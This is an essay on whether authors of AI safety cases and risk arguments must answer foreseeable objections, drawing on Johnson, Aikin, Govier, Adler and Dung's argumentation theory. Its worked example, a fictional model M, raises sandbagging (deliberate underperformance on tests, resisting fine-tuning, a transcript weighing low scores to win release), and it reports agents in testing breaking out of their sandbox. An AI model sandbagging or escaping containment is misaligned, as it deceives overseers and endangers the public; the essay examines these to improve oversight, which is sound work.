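# The duty to answer foreseeable objections in AI safety cases and risk arguments

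## Safety cases, risk arguments and what counts as an objection

The duty to answer foreseeable objections is the obligation of anyone who makes an argument to address the objections they can see coming, instead of waiting for someone to raise them. Philosophers who study argument have disagreed since the 1990s about how far this duty goes, and some doubt that it is a strict duty at all. The question has become practical in AI safety, where companies argue that a system is safe enough to train or release, and researchers, and often the same companies, argue that AI is dangerous. They know many of the likely objections before they publish. But critics can object to the answers too, so it is not obvious how much they need to answer.

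### Safety cases

A safety case is a document in which a developer uses evidence and step-by-step reasoning to argue that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain its spread as a reaction to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that a product was safe by following design rules, which critics said gave developers little reason to assess safety as a whole.

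A safety case must therefore include an argument for why the evidence is enough to conclude that the system is safe. A folder of test results or a checklist of good practice is not enough on its own. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for a large AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause such an event, even if it tried. The evidence includes test reports, expert opinion on where the dangerous capabilities begin, and reports from outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and added software. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues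 offer the example as a rough illustration of what a safety case would look like, and do not claim that a case of this kind would be good enough.

The developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and decision-makers such as a board of directors or a regulator rely on it. Some of this now happens in AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases, its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model moves to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. But in September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

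Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases in AI have drifted from the original practice in other industries, where engineers begin the safety case at the design stage and keep revising it until they retire the system. They argue that AI developers and researchers have mostly treated it as a justification for release, based on tests of a finished model. An author who keeps revising a safety case can also address objections that nobody foresaw in the first version.

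### Risk arguments

A risk argument is an argument that AI, or a particular system, poses a serious danger. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a short one in late 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argued that even a fully aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, could escape human control if its capabilities far exceeded what people can understand. They wanted common safety standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that people can keep control only of what they understand well enough to check, and a critic would probably challenge that premise first.

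People who make risk arguments usually address governments, standard-setters or the public. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* covers a blog post in which OpenAI warned that AI able to improve itself without adequate safeguards could advance faster than people can supervise it, and called for international standards. The blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes a paper on a similar danger by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere, who urged the government to find out quickly what was going on. Often nobody has to accept or reject a risk argument, whereas somebody has to accept or reject a safety case before the one system it covers goes ahead.

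In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system and that regulators weigh it alongside the developer's safety case. They worry that developers leave dangers out of safety cases and that reviewers fail to notice the gaps. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have already reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who first proposed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is a fair point about the history, but it does not settle whether a regulator would learn something from reading both.

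### The core argument and the dialectical tier

The vocabulary for the parts of an argument comes from the philosopher Ralph Johnson's book *Manifest Rationality* (2000). *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal* (Aikin, 2018) sets out the book's central distinction. The "illative core" (illative means "inferential") consists of the premises and the conclusion they support. The "dialectical tier" is the part in which the author answers objections and deals with alternative positions. Johnson wants a dialectical tier because he thinks an argument should be not only rational but visibly so to the people it addresses.

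Accounts of what belongs in the dialectical tier differ slightly. Govier (1998), in *Arguing Forever?*, mentions objections and alternative positions. The teaching notes on Johnson's book in McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson* add that the author should deal with the consequences and implications of the thesis. According to the same notes, Johnson's 2000 definition of an argument required a dialectical tier, so a text without one would not have counted as an argument, but by 2002 he claimed only that a paradigm case of an argument has one.

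In a safety case, the core argument runs from the test results to the claim that the system is safe enough. The dialectical tier is whatever the author says about how that reasoning could fail. The two can appear together. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety case as a single diagram of claims, arguments and evidence, and attaches possible failures to the claims they threaten.

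### Objections, alternative positions and defeaters

An objection is a reason that someone gives, or could give, against a particular part of an argument. Aikin distinguishes four targets: a premise, the step from premises to conclusion, the clarity of the argument, and the conclusion. The meaning of the word is not fully settled. Johnson, commenting on a blog post by van Gelder (2016) about how people generate objections, said that he knew of few papers on the topic and wished the post had distinguished objections from criticisms, rebuttals and counterarguments.

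*How Critical Is The Dialectical Tier? (2010)* describes alternative positions as incompatible with the author's thesis or threatening to it. Someone can hold such a position without finding any fault in the author's premises. For example, if a developer argues for releasing a model to everyone, someone who would release it only to vetted security firms holds an alternative position, but may accept all of the developer's test results.

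A defeater is a consideration that, if it holds, removes the support for a claim or gives reason to think the claim false. Aikin's definition is more exact. Suppose that a person S believes a proposition P on the evidence E. Then D is a defeater for S's justification if and only if

- D is true, or S has justification for believing D; and
- S would no longer have justification for believing P after adding D to E.

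Aikin uses an example of testimony to distinguish the two kinds of defeater. Suppose S believes that a bridge was closed on Monday only because a witness said so. If S then learns that the witness had a motive to lie, this is an undercutting defeater, because S loses the only reason to think the bridge was closed but gains no reason to think it was open. If S instead sees a genuine video from a reputable source of cars crossing the bridge on Monday, this is a rebutting defeater, because S now has good reason to believe that the witness's statement was false.

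Replies also differ in how they work. S might discover that whoever reported the motive had confused the witness with someone else, so the original testimony counts again. S might instead find better witnesses to the closure, so it no longer matters whether the original one was honest. Aikin calls the first a restoring reply and the second a reestablishing reply.

Objections and defeaters are slightly different. An objection is something a person raises, and it can be mistaken, as the rumour about the witness's motive was. On Aikin's definition, a mistaken objection is a defeater only for someone who has justification for believing it. Safety engineers use "defeater" more loosely, and Goemans and colleagues apply it to any essential challenge to a safety argument, even before anyone has established whether the challenge is correct. This is why the definition above includes "if it holds".

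### The case of model M

Clymer and colleagues sort AI safety arguments into four families, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control) or have no inclination to steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). In an inability argument, the author claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Goemans and colleagues call this the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument, so it is a good example.

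Take a fictional model, M. Its developer wants to release it to the public, and argues as follows.

1. A red team listed the ways in which M might carry out a serious cyberattack.
2. The team designed proxy tasks, which are safe exercises meant to be such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those attacks either.
3. M failed the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, that is, after further training on examples of how to do them.
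4. Therefore M cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.

The proxy tasks might be "capture the flag" exercises like those Goemans and colleagues use, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. M is fine-tuned because a model can have abilities that it does not display when simply asked. If M fails even after training on worked solutions, inability becomes the more likely explanation.

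The developer can foresee at least four objections:

- O1: the tasks do not match real attacks.
- O2: M underperformed on purpose.
- O3: tools added after release will raise M's ability.
- O4: the test environment was not isolated.

O1 is an objection to premise 2. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons to take it seriously. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and separate scores may not show what a model can do when it combines its skills. If O1 is right, M might still be harmless, but its failure at the tasks would no longer be a good reason to think so.

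The behaviour alleged in O2 is called sandbagging, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as "intentionally underperforming". O2 is also an undercutting objection, because if M is sandbagging, the test results accurately record what M did but don't show what it can do. Fine-tuning is part of the answer, but Clymer and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently advanced system could resist fine-tuning to hide its capabilities. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but extending that judgement to later models would require new evidence.

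A critic who raises O3 can accept everything the developer says about M as tested. The objection is that people will later use M with added software ("scaffolding") that lets it plan, browse or run programs. Clymer and colleagues point out that advances in scaffolding have caused large jumps in what language models can do, and that a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a given task. While it is only a forecast, O3 undercuts the step from "M could not" to "M will not be able to". If someone built such scaffolding and M used it to break into a well-defended network without human help, that demonstration would rebut the developer's conclusion about the released system.

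O4 is harder to classify. Suppose that the test machines were connected to the internet. If M used the connection to look for help and still failed, the leak, if anything, strengthens the claim of inability. If M could reach the scoring files, or find out that it was being tested, the scores may be worthless. The leak is also dangerous whatever the scores were. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (closing off the test environment) alone. So O4 could be a serious objection to how the developer ran its tests without being a defeater for the claim about M. The template by Goemans and colleagues, written two years before that incident, includes no defeater that covers O4.

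M is a teaching example, and the developers of the strongest models of 2026 could not honestly make the same argument about cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for those that could open unprecedented new ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety Systems* now lists a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that deals with its "critical cybersecurity capabilities". Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as strong for weak systems but poor at scaling to powerful ones, and predicted that developers would move on to the other families of argument.

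In *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, Johnson (2007) asks how an author should anticipate objections, which ones to deal with, and what it takes to deal with one successfully. For M, at least part of the first task is done, since the developer knows of O1 to O4 before release. That leaves the questions of which of them it must answer and when it may stop.

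## Why authors owe answers to objections, and the case that they do not

M's developer could publish its four-step argument without objections O1 to O4 and let critics raise them. Johnson would regard the result as unfinished. The philosopher Jonathan Adler, a critic of Johnson's, thinks that an argument can be perfectly good without replies to objections.

### Johnson's argument for the duty

Aikin sets out Johnson's reasoning as a short argument:

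1. Every argument must be an exercise in manifest rationality.
2. An argument is manifestly rational only if it has a dialectical tier.
3. Therefore, every argument must have a dialectical tier.

Reasoning is manifestly rational if it is rational and everyone involved can see that it is. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

In *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*, Johnson (1999) begins from the view that the main purpose of argument is rational persuasion, though people also argue for other purposes, such as to inquire or to castigate. Rational persuasion means getting someone to accept a conclusion because of the reasons for it. This supports premise 1, because reasons can persuade in this way only if the audience is able to see that they are good. Someone who accepts a proof they cannot follow is trusting its author. Aikin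 also finds a moral idea here. To argue with people is to treat them as rational, and rational people presumably had reasons for the view they already hold, so they deserve to hear why those reasons are not good enough.

The case for premise 2 is that people argue about things others dispute. The audience will usually know of some objections, and Johnson thinks rational listeners should withhold agreement until they learn how the author would deal with them. In his 2007 paper, Johnson mentions the biologist Francis Collins, who wrote that C. S. Lewis seemed to know all of Collins's objections to religious faith and always addressed them within a page or two. Sometimes the author has to invent the objector. *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (Johnson, 2002) takes an example from *On Liberty*, in which John Stuart Mill argues that anyone who silences a discussion assumes their own infallibility.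 Mill then imagines someone replying that a government assumes no more infallibility when it forbids the spread of error than when it does anything else on its own judgement, and he answers that it assumes much more.

Johnson restricts his claim to arguments that aim at rational persuasion, and he mainly has written texts in mind. A reader, unlike someone in a conversation, cannot interrupt to raise objections. A safety case is a written argument that aims at rational persuasion, so his claim covers it.

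Johnson gives two justifications. The first is that an audience with reasons for doubt needs more than the reasons in favour, and the second is that an author who ignores objections does not look rational. He illustrated the second with his own paper, which defended the dialectical tier after Govier had published objections to it. He admitted that ignoring her objections might have been rational, but said it would not have looked rational and the audience would have wondered what was the matter with him.

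The two justifications lead to different conclusions when an objection is mistaken. In *How Critical Is The Dialectical Tier?*, Liang and Xie trace how Johnson came to rely on the second. In a 1983 textbook with J. A. Blair, he treated answering objections as part of giving sufficient support for a conclusion. Later he appealed to rationality, and finally to manifest rationality, because an author bound only by rationality could sometimes ignore a criticism. Manifest rationality also led him to his most disputed claim, that authors must answer even criticisms they know to be misguided.

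### What an unanswered objection does to the hearer

Reasoning can be sound even if the reader cannot see that it is, so appearances may seem a weak basis for a duty to answer objections. Ohler (2004), in *Rational Argumentation and the Dialectical Tier*, reports an objection of this kind by Hans Hansen. Hansen argued that manifest rationality concerns how an author presents reasoning, not how good the reasoning is, so a duty to answer misguided objections belongs to rhetoric rather than logic.

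Aikin gives the duty a different basis, in what the hearer has justification for believing:

1. An author offers a hearer the evidence E for the proposition P.
2. The hearer has an objection D, and if D holds, E no longer supports P.
3. Until the hearer sees that D fails, it is not rational for them to accept P on the basis of E.
4. So an author who wants the hearer to accept P rationally must show that D fails, or find other support for P.

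Aikin thinks step 3 holds even if the hearer has no good grounds for the objection. He wants authors to address the hearer's own objections first, and then those the hearer would probably meet in similar discussions.

Suppose a member of the developer's board has read about sandbagging and cannot tell from the scores whether M was unable or unwilling to do the tasks. To accept the safety case, the board member would have to guess that M was unable.

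Aikin's two kinds of reply would help the board member in different ways. For a restoring reply, the developer might train several copies of M to underperform on purpose and show that its fine-tuning restores their full ability every time. This suggests that fine-tuning would have exposed M too, so the original scores count as evidence again. For a re-establishing reply, the developer might produce training records in which M never completed a task as long as a real attack, even in ordinary programming work where the training rewarded success. The board member could then set the scores aside and accept the conclusion based on the records. But the developer would have to rewrite its case, because the conclusion would now depend on evidence that was not among the premises. A critic might also ask whether M held back during training, and such an exchange could go on for a long time, which is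 the regress that worries Govier.

Aikin's account has a difficulty. By his definition, a false objection that the hearer believes for no good reason is not a defeater. Yet he also says that such an objection makes it irrational for the hearer to accept the conclusion.

He could remove the conflict by counting any sincere doubt as a defeater. This is somewhat plausible, because it is hardly rational to rely on a witness you believe is lying, even if your grounds for that belief are poor. But then the author would owe more answers to a more gullible audience. Suppose the board member has also seen a screenshot of a chat in which M generated text claiming that it was hiding its abilities. Users can easily get a chatbot to produce such text, so the screenshot is very poor evidence. The developer would owe the board member an answer about it if every sincere doubt counted, but not if only true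 or reasonable doubts did. The choice between these standards matters less for O2, because safety researchers have given reasons to take sandbagging seriously.

In another respect, Aikin's definition makes the duty larger, because a true objection can be a defeater even if the hearer has never thought of it. If M did sandbag, the board has no justification for relying on the scores, even if nobody on the board has heard of sandbagging. So an author has to do more than satisfy the audience, because a poorly informed board would be easy to satisfy.

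### The case against the duty

Adler (2004), in *Shedding Dialectical Tiers*, denies that an author must respond to objections to present a good argument. His main reason is that the duty would demand too much of people who argue and would harm the practice of arguing. He agrees that answering objections is valuable, but he thinks there are better ways to get them answered, because people pursue knowledge together.

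According to Aikin, Adler allows that arguers have an "imperfect duty" to deal with objections. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to give to charity, leaves people free to decide when to act and how much to do. For Adler, arguers owe this duty to themselves and their own views, and disagreement alone does not defeat an argument. Aikin also quotes Adler as saying that an arguer with good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it "without having to explain why it fails".

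The work of answering objections is a strong reason against a strict duty. Anyone can raise O2 in a sentence, but answering it may take the developer weeks of training and testing, time it could have spent looking for other dangers. Johnson himself quotes an email from the philosopher John Searle, who said that if he responded to everyone who objected to his views, he would have time for nothing else. A strict duty would also be hardest on authors with little time or money, some of whom might not publish useful but unfinished arguments.

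The author is also not always the best person to answer an objection. A specialist in fine-tuning might answer O2 better than the people who wrote the safety case. In a research community, one person can publish a result, a second can attack it, and a third can show that the attack fails. Readers then have both the objection and the answer without any one person having to do all the work.

Ohler's *A Dialectical Tier Within Reason* (2003) raises a different objection, to Johnson's definition of rationality as the disposition to use, give and act on reasons. This definition explains why an argument needs premises, but Ohler thinks it explains why an argument needs replies to objections only if adding reasons is enough to make an argument more rational, which seems wrong to her. She also remarks that having to answer criticisms one knows to be misguided is, in an important sense, "quite irrational".

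Aikin treats this remark as an objection to the dialectical tier, but Ohler defends the tier on other grounds. She borrows the philosopher Chaim Perelman's idea that what is reasonable depends on the audience's beliefs and circumstances. She concludes that an author must answer an objection the audience still holds, even if the author knows it is misguided, but may leave it out if the audience knows this too. She followed this rule in her 2004 thesis, where she said that she did not find Govier's regress objection very damaging but had to answer it because her readers would require it.

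Liang and Xie also want to narrow the duty, not abolish it. They think the point of considering objections is to find the strongest reasons and so make a better argument. A misguided or unreasonable objection cannot help with that, so they would excuse authors from answering it. In their view, Johnson mixes two principles: that authors should answer objections that could undermine the argument, and that they should answer whatever they must to display their rationality. They put the search for a better argument first because it will also display the author's rationality, while trying to display rationality may not lead to a better argument.

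They also take up a warning from the argumentation theorist Frans van Eemeren that an author can pretend to deal with every criticism while answering only the easy ones. In a safety case, a developer could seem thorough by answering fifty weak objections about M, and a tired reviewer might not notice that O2 was missing.

Johnson can reply that an answer may be valuable even if the argument stays the same. In *Responding To Objections* (2006), he calls the ability to withstand serious objections a key sign of a good argument, and says that responses from others let the author test for it. If the developer can answer O2 without changing a premise, the board has more reason to trust the case than before. But Liang and Xie quote him saying that a stronger objection makes a better test, and by that standard an answer to the screenshot would test very little. He also claims that critics benefit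 by learning why their criticism was poor. This is a real benefit, but it is hard to see why a developer with limited time should have to provide it.

### How well Aikin's replies work

Aikin answers these critics with an example. A speaker knows a subject very well, and a hearer knows enough to raise concerns. The speaker has known about these concerns for years and has good reasons not to take them too seriously. Aikin stipulates that the speaker's evidence supports the conclusion. The speaker sees no point in going through the concerns again, but to the hearer they seem to seriously undermine the argument, and the speaker's silence looks like dogmatism.

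Aikin says the speaker's argument succeeds in an absolute sense, because it is good whoever is listening, but fails in a relational sense, because it has not given this hearer reasons she can recognise as good. He accepts that relational success depends on absolute success, since to evaluate an argument is always in part to ask whether its premises support its conclusion. But he thinks people can only answer that using the beliefs and doubts they already have, so an author who wants to convince them has to start from those.

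This leaves little disagreement with Ohler. If the author and audience both know that an objection is misguided, nobody in the audience needs an answer, and Aikin has no reason to demand one.

The reply to Liang and Xie works only when someone in the audience holds the weak objection. When nobody does, their advice to leave it out seems right. But Aikin's example is unusually favourable to the author, because he stipulates that the speaker is right. In practice, people often disagree about whether an objection is weak, and the author has an interest in thinking it is. A developer that wrongly believes M is too simple to sandbag will feel just as entitled to dismiss O2 as Aikin's expert does. If the developer writes down its reason, even in a paragraph, someone else can check it. This is a good reason to answer an objection that seems weak to the author but would be serious if correct, even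 if nobody in the audience has thought of it.

Aikin's reply to Adler is the least successful. He shows that the hearer needs to see why the objection fails, but not that she needs to learn this from the speaker. If another expert has already explained it, or she can look it up, she can rationally accept the conclusion even if the speaker never mentioned the objection, which is how Adler's division of labour is supposed to work. Aikin also does not say how much effort an author should have to make. To show that the author must answer, he needs a further premise, perhaps that nobody else can answer, that others could do so only with much more effort, or that the hearer has to decide before anyone else answers.

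A social view of knowledge can still give authors some responsibility for objections. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, Johnson quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who wrote *Knowledge in a Social World*. Goldman says that scholars should report existing findings that could support predictable objections when they first defend a conclusion, not only when critics respond. This is reasonable, since scholars who have just studied a topic usually know these findings already.

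### When only the author can see the evidence

Critics can share the work of answering objections only if they have access to the evidence. For O2, they would need to fine-tune M themselves or read the full records of its training and tests. Before release, only the developer can do this unless it gives others access. Outsiders can still argue that M may have underperformed on purpose, and show that other models have done so, but they cannot find out whether M did. If the developer says nothing, the doubt remains no matter how many able critics take part.

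Sometimes only the author has the evidence for an objection. Suppose M writes out its reasoning during the tests, and in one transcript it considers scoring low so that the developer will release it. The developer investigates, concludes that M was repeating a story from its training data, and leaves the transcript out of the safety case. Critics might raise O2 in general terms, but they could not cite this transcript. If the developer had good reason for its conclusion, Adler's rule seems to permit the omission, even though the board would be approving the release without knowing about evidence that could have changed its mind.

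On Aikin's definition, the transcript may already be a defeater, because M did write those words and the board might lose its justification if it learned of them. The developer's explanation might restore that justification, but the board can judge whether it does only if it sees both the transcript and the explanation.

The developer could tell the board that it has looked into sandbagging and is satisfied, but the board would have to take its word. The developer wants to release M, so it resembles the witness with a motive to lie in Aikin's example. It may well be telling the truth, and a record of admitting inconvenient results would make it more credible. But the board would still be no better able to judge the argument about M.

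Adler could reply that all this supports giving outsiders access, not making authors answer objections. If outside reviewers could fine-tune M and read every transcript, they could share the work in the way he recommends. This is largely right, but the developer has to grant the access, and reviewers with a few weeks and a million pages of transcripts may never find the relevant page. So the developer still has to point out the evidence that supports an objection, even if it leaves the answer to someone else. This duty is smaller than Johnson's and close to the one Goldman describes. The developer also need not publish everything, since it can show reviewers in confidence any details that would help attackers.

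Time is also a problem for Adler's view. Scholars can argue about a theory for decades without much harm, but a board has to decide on a particular day whether to release M. If someone outside the company finds out a year later that O2 was correct, people may already have used M in an attack.

Adler's view fits most public risk arguments much better. When Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system, they rely mainly on general claims about human understanding and control. Anyone can dispute these claims, and anyone who accepts them can answer the critics. There is also usually no deadline for deciding. Altman and Brockman might persuade more people if they answered the obvious objections, but it does not seem wrong for them to publish a short warning and let others work out the details.

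The fit is worse when a risk argument depends on private evidence. If a company warns that AI is about to escape human control, and bases this on tests of a model that nobody else can use, its readers, like M's board, can't tell whether the company has exaggerated the danger, and outside critics can't find out for them. The company should therefore report any results that count against its warning. The opposite can happen with a safety case. If a developer publishes M's weights, the files needed to run and retrain it, outsiders can investigate O2, but only after the release, when the developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

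## How answering every objection leads to a regress

When M's developer answers O2, the answer is a new argument, and critics can dispute its premises just as they disputed the original ones. If every argument needs replies to objections, the answer to O2 needs them as well, and so does each reply after that. Govier, herself a philosopher of argument, raised this as an objection to Johnson's theory. Aikin sets out her reasoning in four steps:

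1. Every argument must have a dialectical tier.
2. Dialectical tiers are arguments, or contain arguments.
3. Therefore, every dialectical tier must have a dialectical tier.
4. Therefore, every argument has an infinite number of dialectical tiers.

People do finish giving good arguments, so step 4 can't be right, and the mistake must be in step 1 or step 2. Step 2 is hard to deny, because a reply without reasons hardly answers an objection. Govier blamed step 1. She wrote that Johnson's tier would really be "a staircase that mounts forever", in a passage he quotes in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*.

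Govier had already met the problem in her earlier paper, when she asked how to judge whether a reply is good enough. One option is to accept any reply, which she rejects as plainly not what Johnson meant. Another is to check only whether the reply's premises support its conclusion. She finds this unsatisfactory too, because the reasons for wanting a dialectical tier apply to replies as much as to the main argument. If M's board should not accept the test scores until it has heard about sandbagging, it is hard to see why it should accept the developer's answer about fine-tuning before hearing whether M could have resisted the fine-tuning. The remaining option is to judge the reply by how well it deals with objections to itself, which starts the regress.

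An infinite regress is not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines one as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. The whole numbers, for example, form a regress by that definition. A regress counts against a theory if it reveals some other fault in the theory, or if the regress itself is faulty. A duty to answer every objection has such a fault, because nobody can write infinitely many replies and it makes little sense to oblige people to do so. Govier adds in a note that authors realistically face an indefinitely long regress, and that even this would be rather undesirable in practice.

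### Depth, breadth and time

Govier's discussion contains three problems that are easy to confuse. The four steps above describe the problem of depth, which is that replies to objections need further replies.

Breadth is the number of objections and alternative positions at any one level. Govier's example is a proposal for Canada to sell a nuclear reactor to China. People might favour the sale for political reasons, to help Canada's economy, or because they think that this kind of reactor is the safest, that China would otherwise burn more coal, or that another country would sell China a reactor anyway. Govier counts these as different positions, so an opponent who wanted to deal with every alternative would have to address each one.

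The problem of time is that people keep raising new objections. Govier imagines completing her case for a conclusion on 30 November 1997, after years of work, and someone studying it on 1 December and coming up with a new objection.

Each problem can occur without the others. A claim might face five hundred objections, each with a short and decisive answer. Another might face only one, but the answer to it raises a second objection, the answer to that raises a third, and so on. An author who has answered every objection raised so far may still face a new one later.

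The problems also need different remedies. An author can reduce the breadth by answering only serious objections, and can deal with the problem of time by claiming to have answered only the objections raised by a certain date, as in Govier's Good Case. Neither remedy solves the problem of depth, because one serious objection to each reply keeps the series going.

In 1999, Johnson distinguished the "Regress Problem" from the "Discrimination Problem" of choosing which objections to answer. He thought that choosing is mainly a problem for authors revising an argument after critics have responded, while the regress mainly affects authors who are still constructing one and have to imagine the objections. For the regress, he suggested that authors should deal with the objections their audience can reasonably expect them to deal with. This mostly limits how many objections they must answer at each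 level. It would limit the number of levels only if the audience stopped expecting answers at some point, and a board that has followed an argument about sandbagging through three rounds will probably want to hear the fourth.

### How quickly the replies multiply

Suppose that critics have five objections to every argument, including every reply. The developer writes five replies to the objections to its core argument. These replies attract 25 objections, the next 25 replies attract 125, and the next 125 attract 625. To answer everything to a depth of four, the developer must write

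5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 replies.

At one working day per reply and 260 working days a year, this would take one person three years. A fifth level would add 3,125 replies and another twelve years.

Limiting either breadth or depth greatly reduces the number of replies needed. With two objections per argument and the same depth of four, the developer needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 replies. With five objections per argument and a depth of two, the developer needs 5 + 25 = 30. But without a limit on depth, even one objection per argument leads to an endless series of replies.

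Real objections would probably not multiply this steadily, partly because critics repeat themselves. Johnson distinguishes an objection-type from an objection-token, so one answer is enough when two critics make the same objection. The same objection can also recur at different levels. For example, a critic could say of almost every reply about M that the people who ran the experiment work for a company that wants to release M. Having an outside team repeat the main experiments might answer that objection everywhere it occurs.

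Objections may also become rarer as the discussion goes on. Suppose there are five objections to the core argument and each reply attracts half a new objection on average. The expected number of replies is then 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., which adds up to 10. In general, if there are *n* objections to the core argument and each reply attracts *r* new ones on average, the expected total is *n*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1 and infinite when *r* is 1 or more. At *r* = 0.9, five initial objections lead to an expected 50 replies.

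So whether the developer faces a regress in practice depends on the kind of reply it gives. A reply that introduces a new, untested assumption about how M works will tend to raise more objections than it settles, while one that uses evidence the critics already accept may raise none.

### Attack and defence in Dung's framework

The board cannot work out what to believe at a given point in the exchange by counting replies. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory that helps with this, called abstract argumentation. It leaves out the content of the arguments and represents only which arguments attack which.

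A set of arguments *S* defends an argument *X* if, for every argument that attacks *X*, some member of *S* attacks that attacker. The "grounded extension" is the set of arguments that a cautious reader would accept. For a finite collection of arguments, the reader can find it as follows:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Add every argument that the accepted arguments defend.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to add.

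Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set *S* for which *F*(*S*) = *S*.

Here is how the exchange about O2 might go, with each argument attacking the one before it:

- A0 (developer): M failed the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, so it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.
- A1 (critic): M underperformed on purpose. This is O2.
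- A2 (developer): Fine-tuning on worked solutions would have brought out any ability that M was hiding.
- A3 (critic): M may have resisted the fine-tuning.
- A4 (developer): We trained copies of M to underperform on purpose, and fine-tuning restored their full ability every time.
- A5 (critic): You taught those copies how to underperform. A model that learned to do it by itself might hide its ability in a way that fine-tuning does not affect.

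If the exchange stops at A4, nothing attacks A4, so the reader accepts it. A4 defends A2 against A3, so the reader accepts A2 too, and A2 in turn defends A0, the developer's core argument, against A1. If the critic adds A5 to attack A4, the reader rejects all three of the developer's arguments.

| Last argument | Accepted first | Added next | Added last | Does the core argument survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
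| A4 (developer) | A4 | A2 | A0 | Yes |
| A5 (critic) | A5 | A3 | A1 | No |

In a simple chain like this, whoever speaks last wins, so a fixed cut-off decides the result regardless of how good the arguments are. Suppose the company limits safety cases to two rounds of replies. The developer then has the last word, and its core argument survives however bad A4 is. If the rule instead gave critics a final comment, the core argument would fail, even if A5 were silly. To justify stopping at A4, the developer needs a reason to think there is no good objection to it, and the fact that nobody had a chance to make one is not such a reason.

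The more objections a developer has to answer, the more likely it is that at least one reply will fail. Suppose the developer writes all 780 replies, one for each objection, and a critic finds an unanswered objection to one of the 625 replies at the deepest level. That reply fails, so the objection it was meant to answer stands. That objection defeats the reply one level up, and the failure spreads up to the core argument. If each reply had a 99.9% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all 780 were sound would be only about 46%. The developer could reduce this risk by giving two independent answers to the most important objections.

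Dung's theory exaggerates this danger, because in its basic form every attack succeeds completely unless something defeats it. A small doubt about how the developer trained one of its copies of M would make the board slightly less confident without defeating the safety case. The theory also has no direct way to represent a re-establishing reply, which supports the conclusion with new evidence such as M's training records. Such a reply leaves O2 unanswered but can succeed even if A0 fails. Authors who are many replies deep might do well to look for an argument of this kind, although critics can object to it too.

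If the chain has no end, so that A6 attacks A5, A7 attacks A6, and so on, then every argument has an attacker. The reader therefore has nothing to accept at the start, and so no accepted argument that could defend another. The grounded extension is empty, and the cautious reader accepts neither the developer's core argument nor O2.

This does not mean that M is dangerous. Dung also defined a more permissive standard, under which a reader may accept any set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together answer every attack on them. A reader can then accept either all of the developer's arguments (A0, A2, A4 and so on) or all of the critic's (A1, A3, A5 and so on), so people can keep whatever trust or suspicion of the developer they started with. But the board needs a positive reason to think that M is safe enough, and an endless exchange does not provide one.

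### Limiting which arguments need a tier

Johnson's reply to Govier in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* has three parts. He first says she overlooked that he had restricted the tier to paradigm cases, though he accepts the blame because his book was confusing. This restriction contradicts step 1, so steps 3 and 4 no longer follow.

*The Dialectical Tier Revisited* reports a rejoinder from Hansen, who asks how the arguments that do need a dialectical tier avoid the regress. Johnson says he will not attempt to deal with this objection in that paper.

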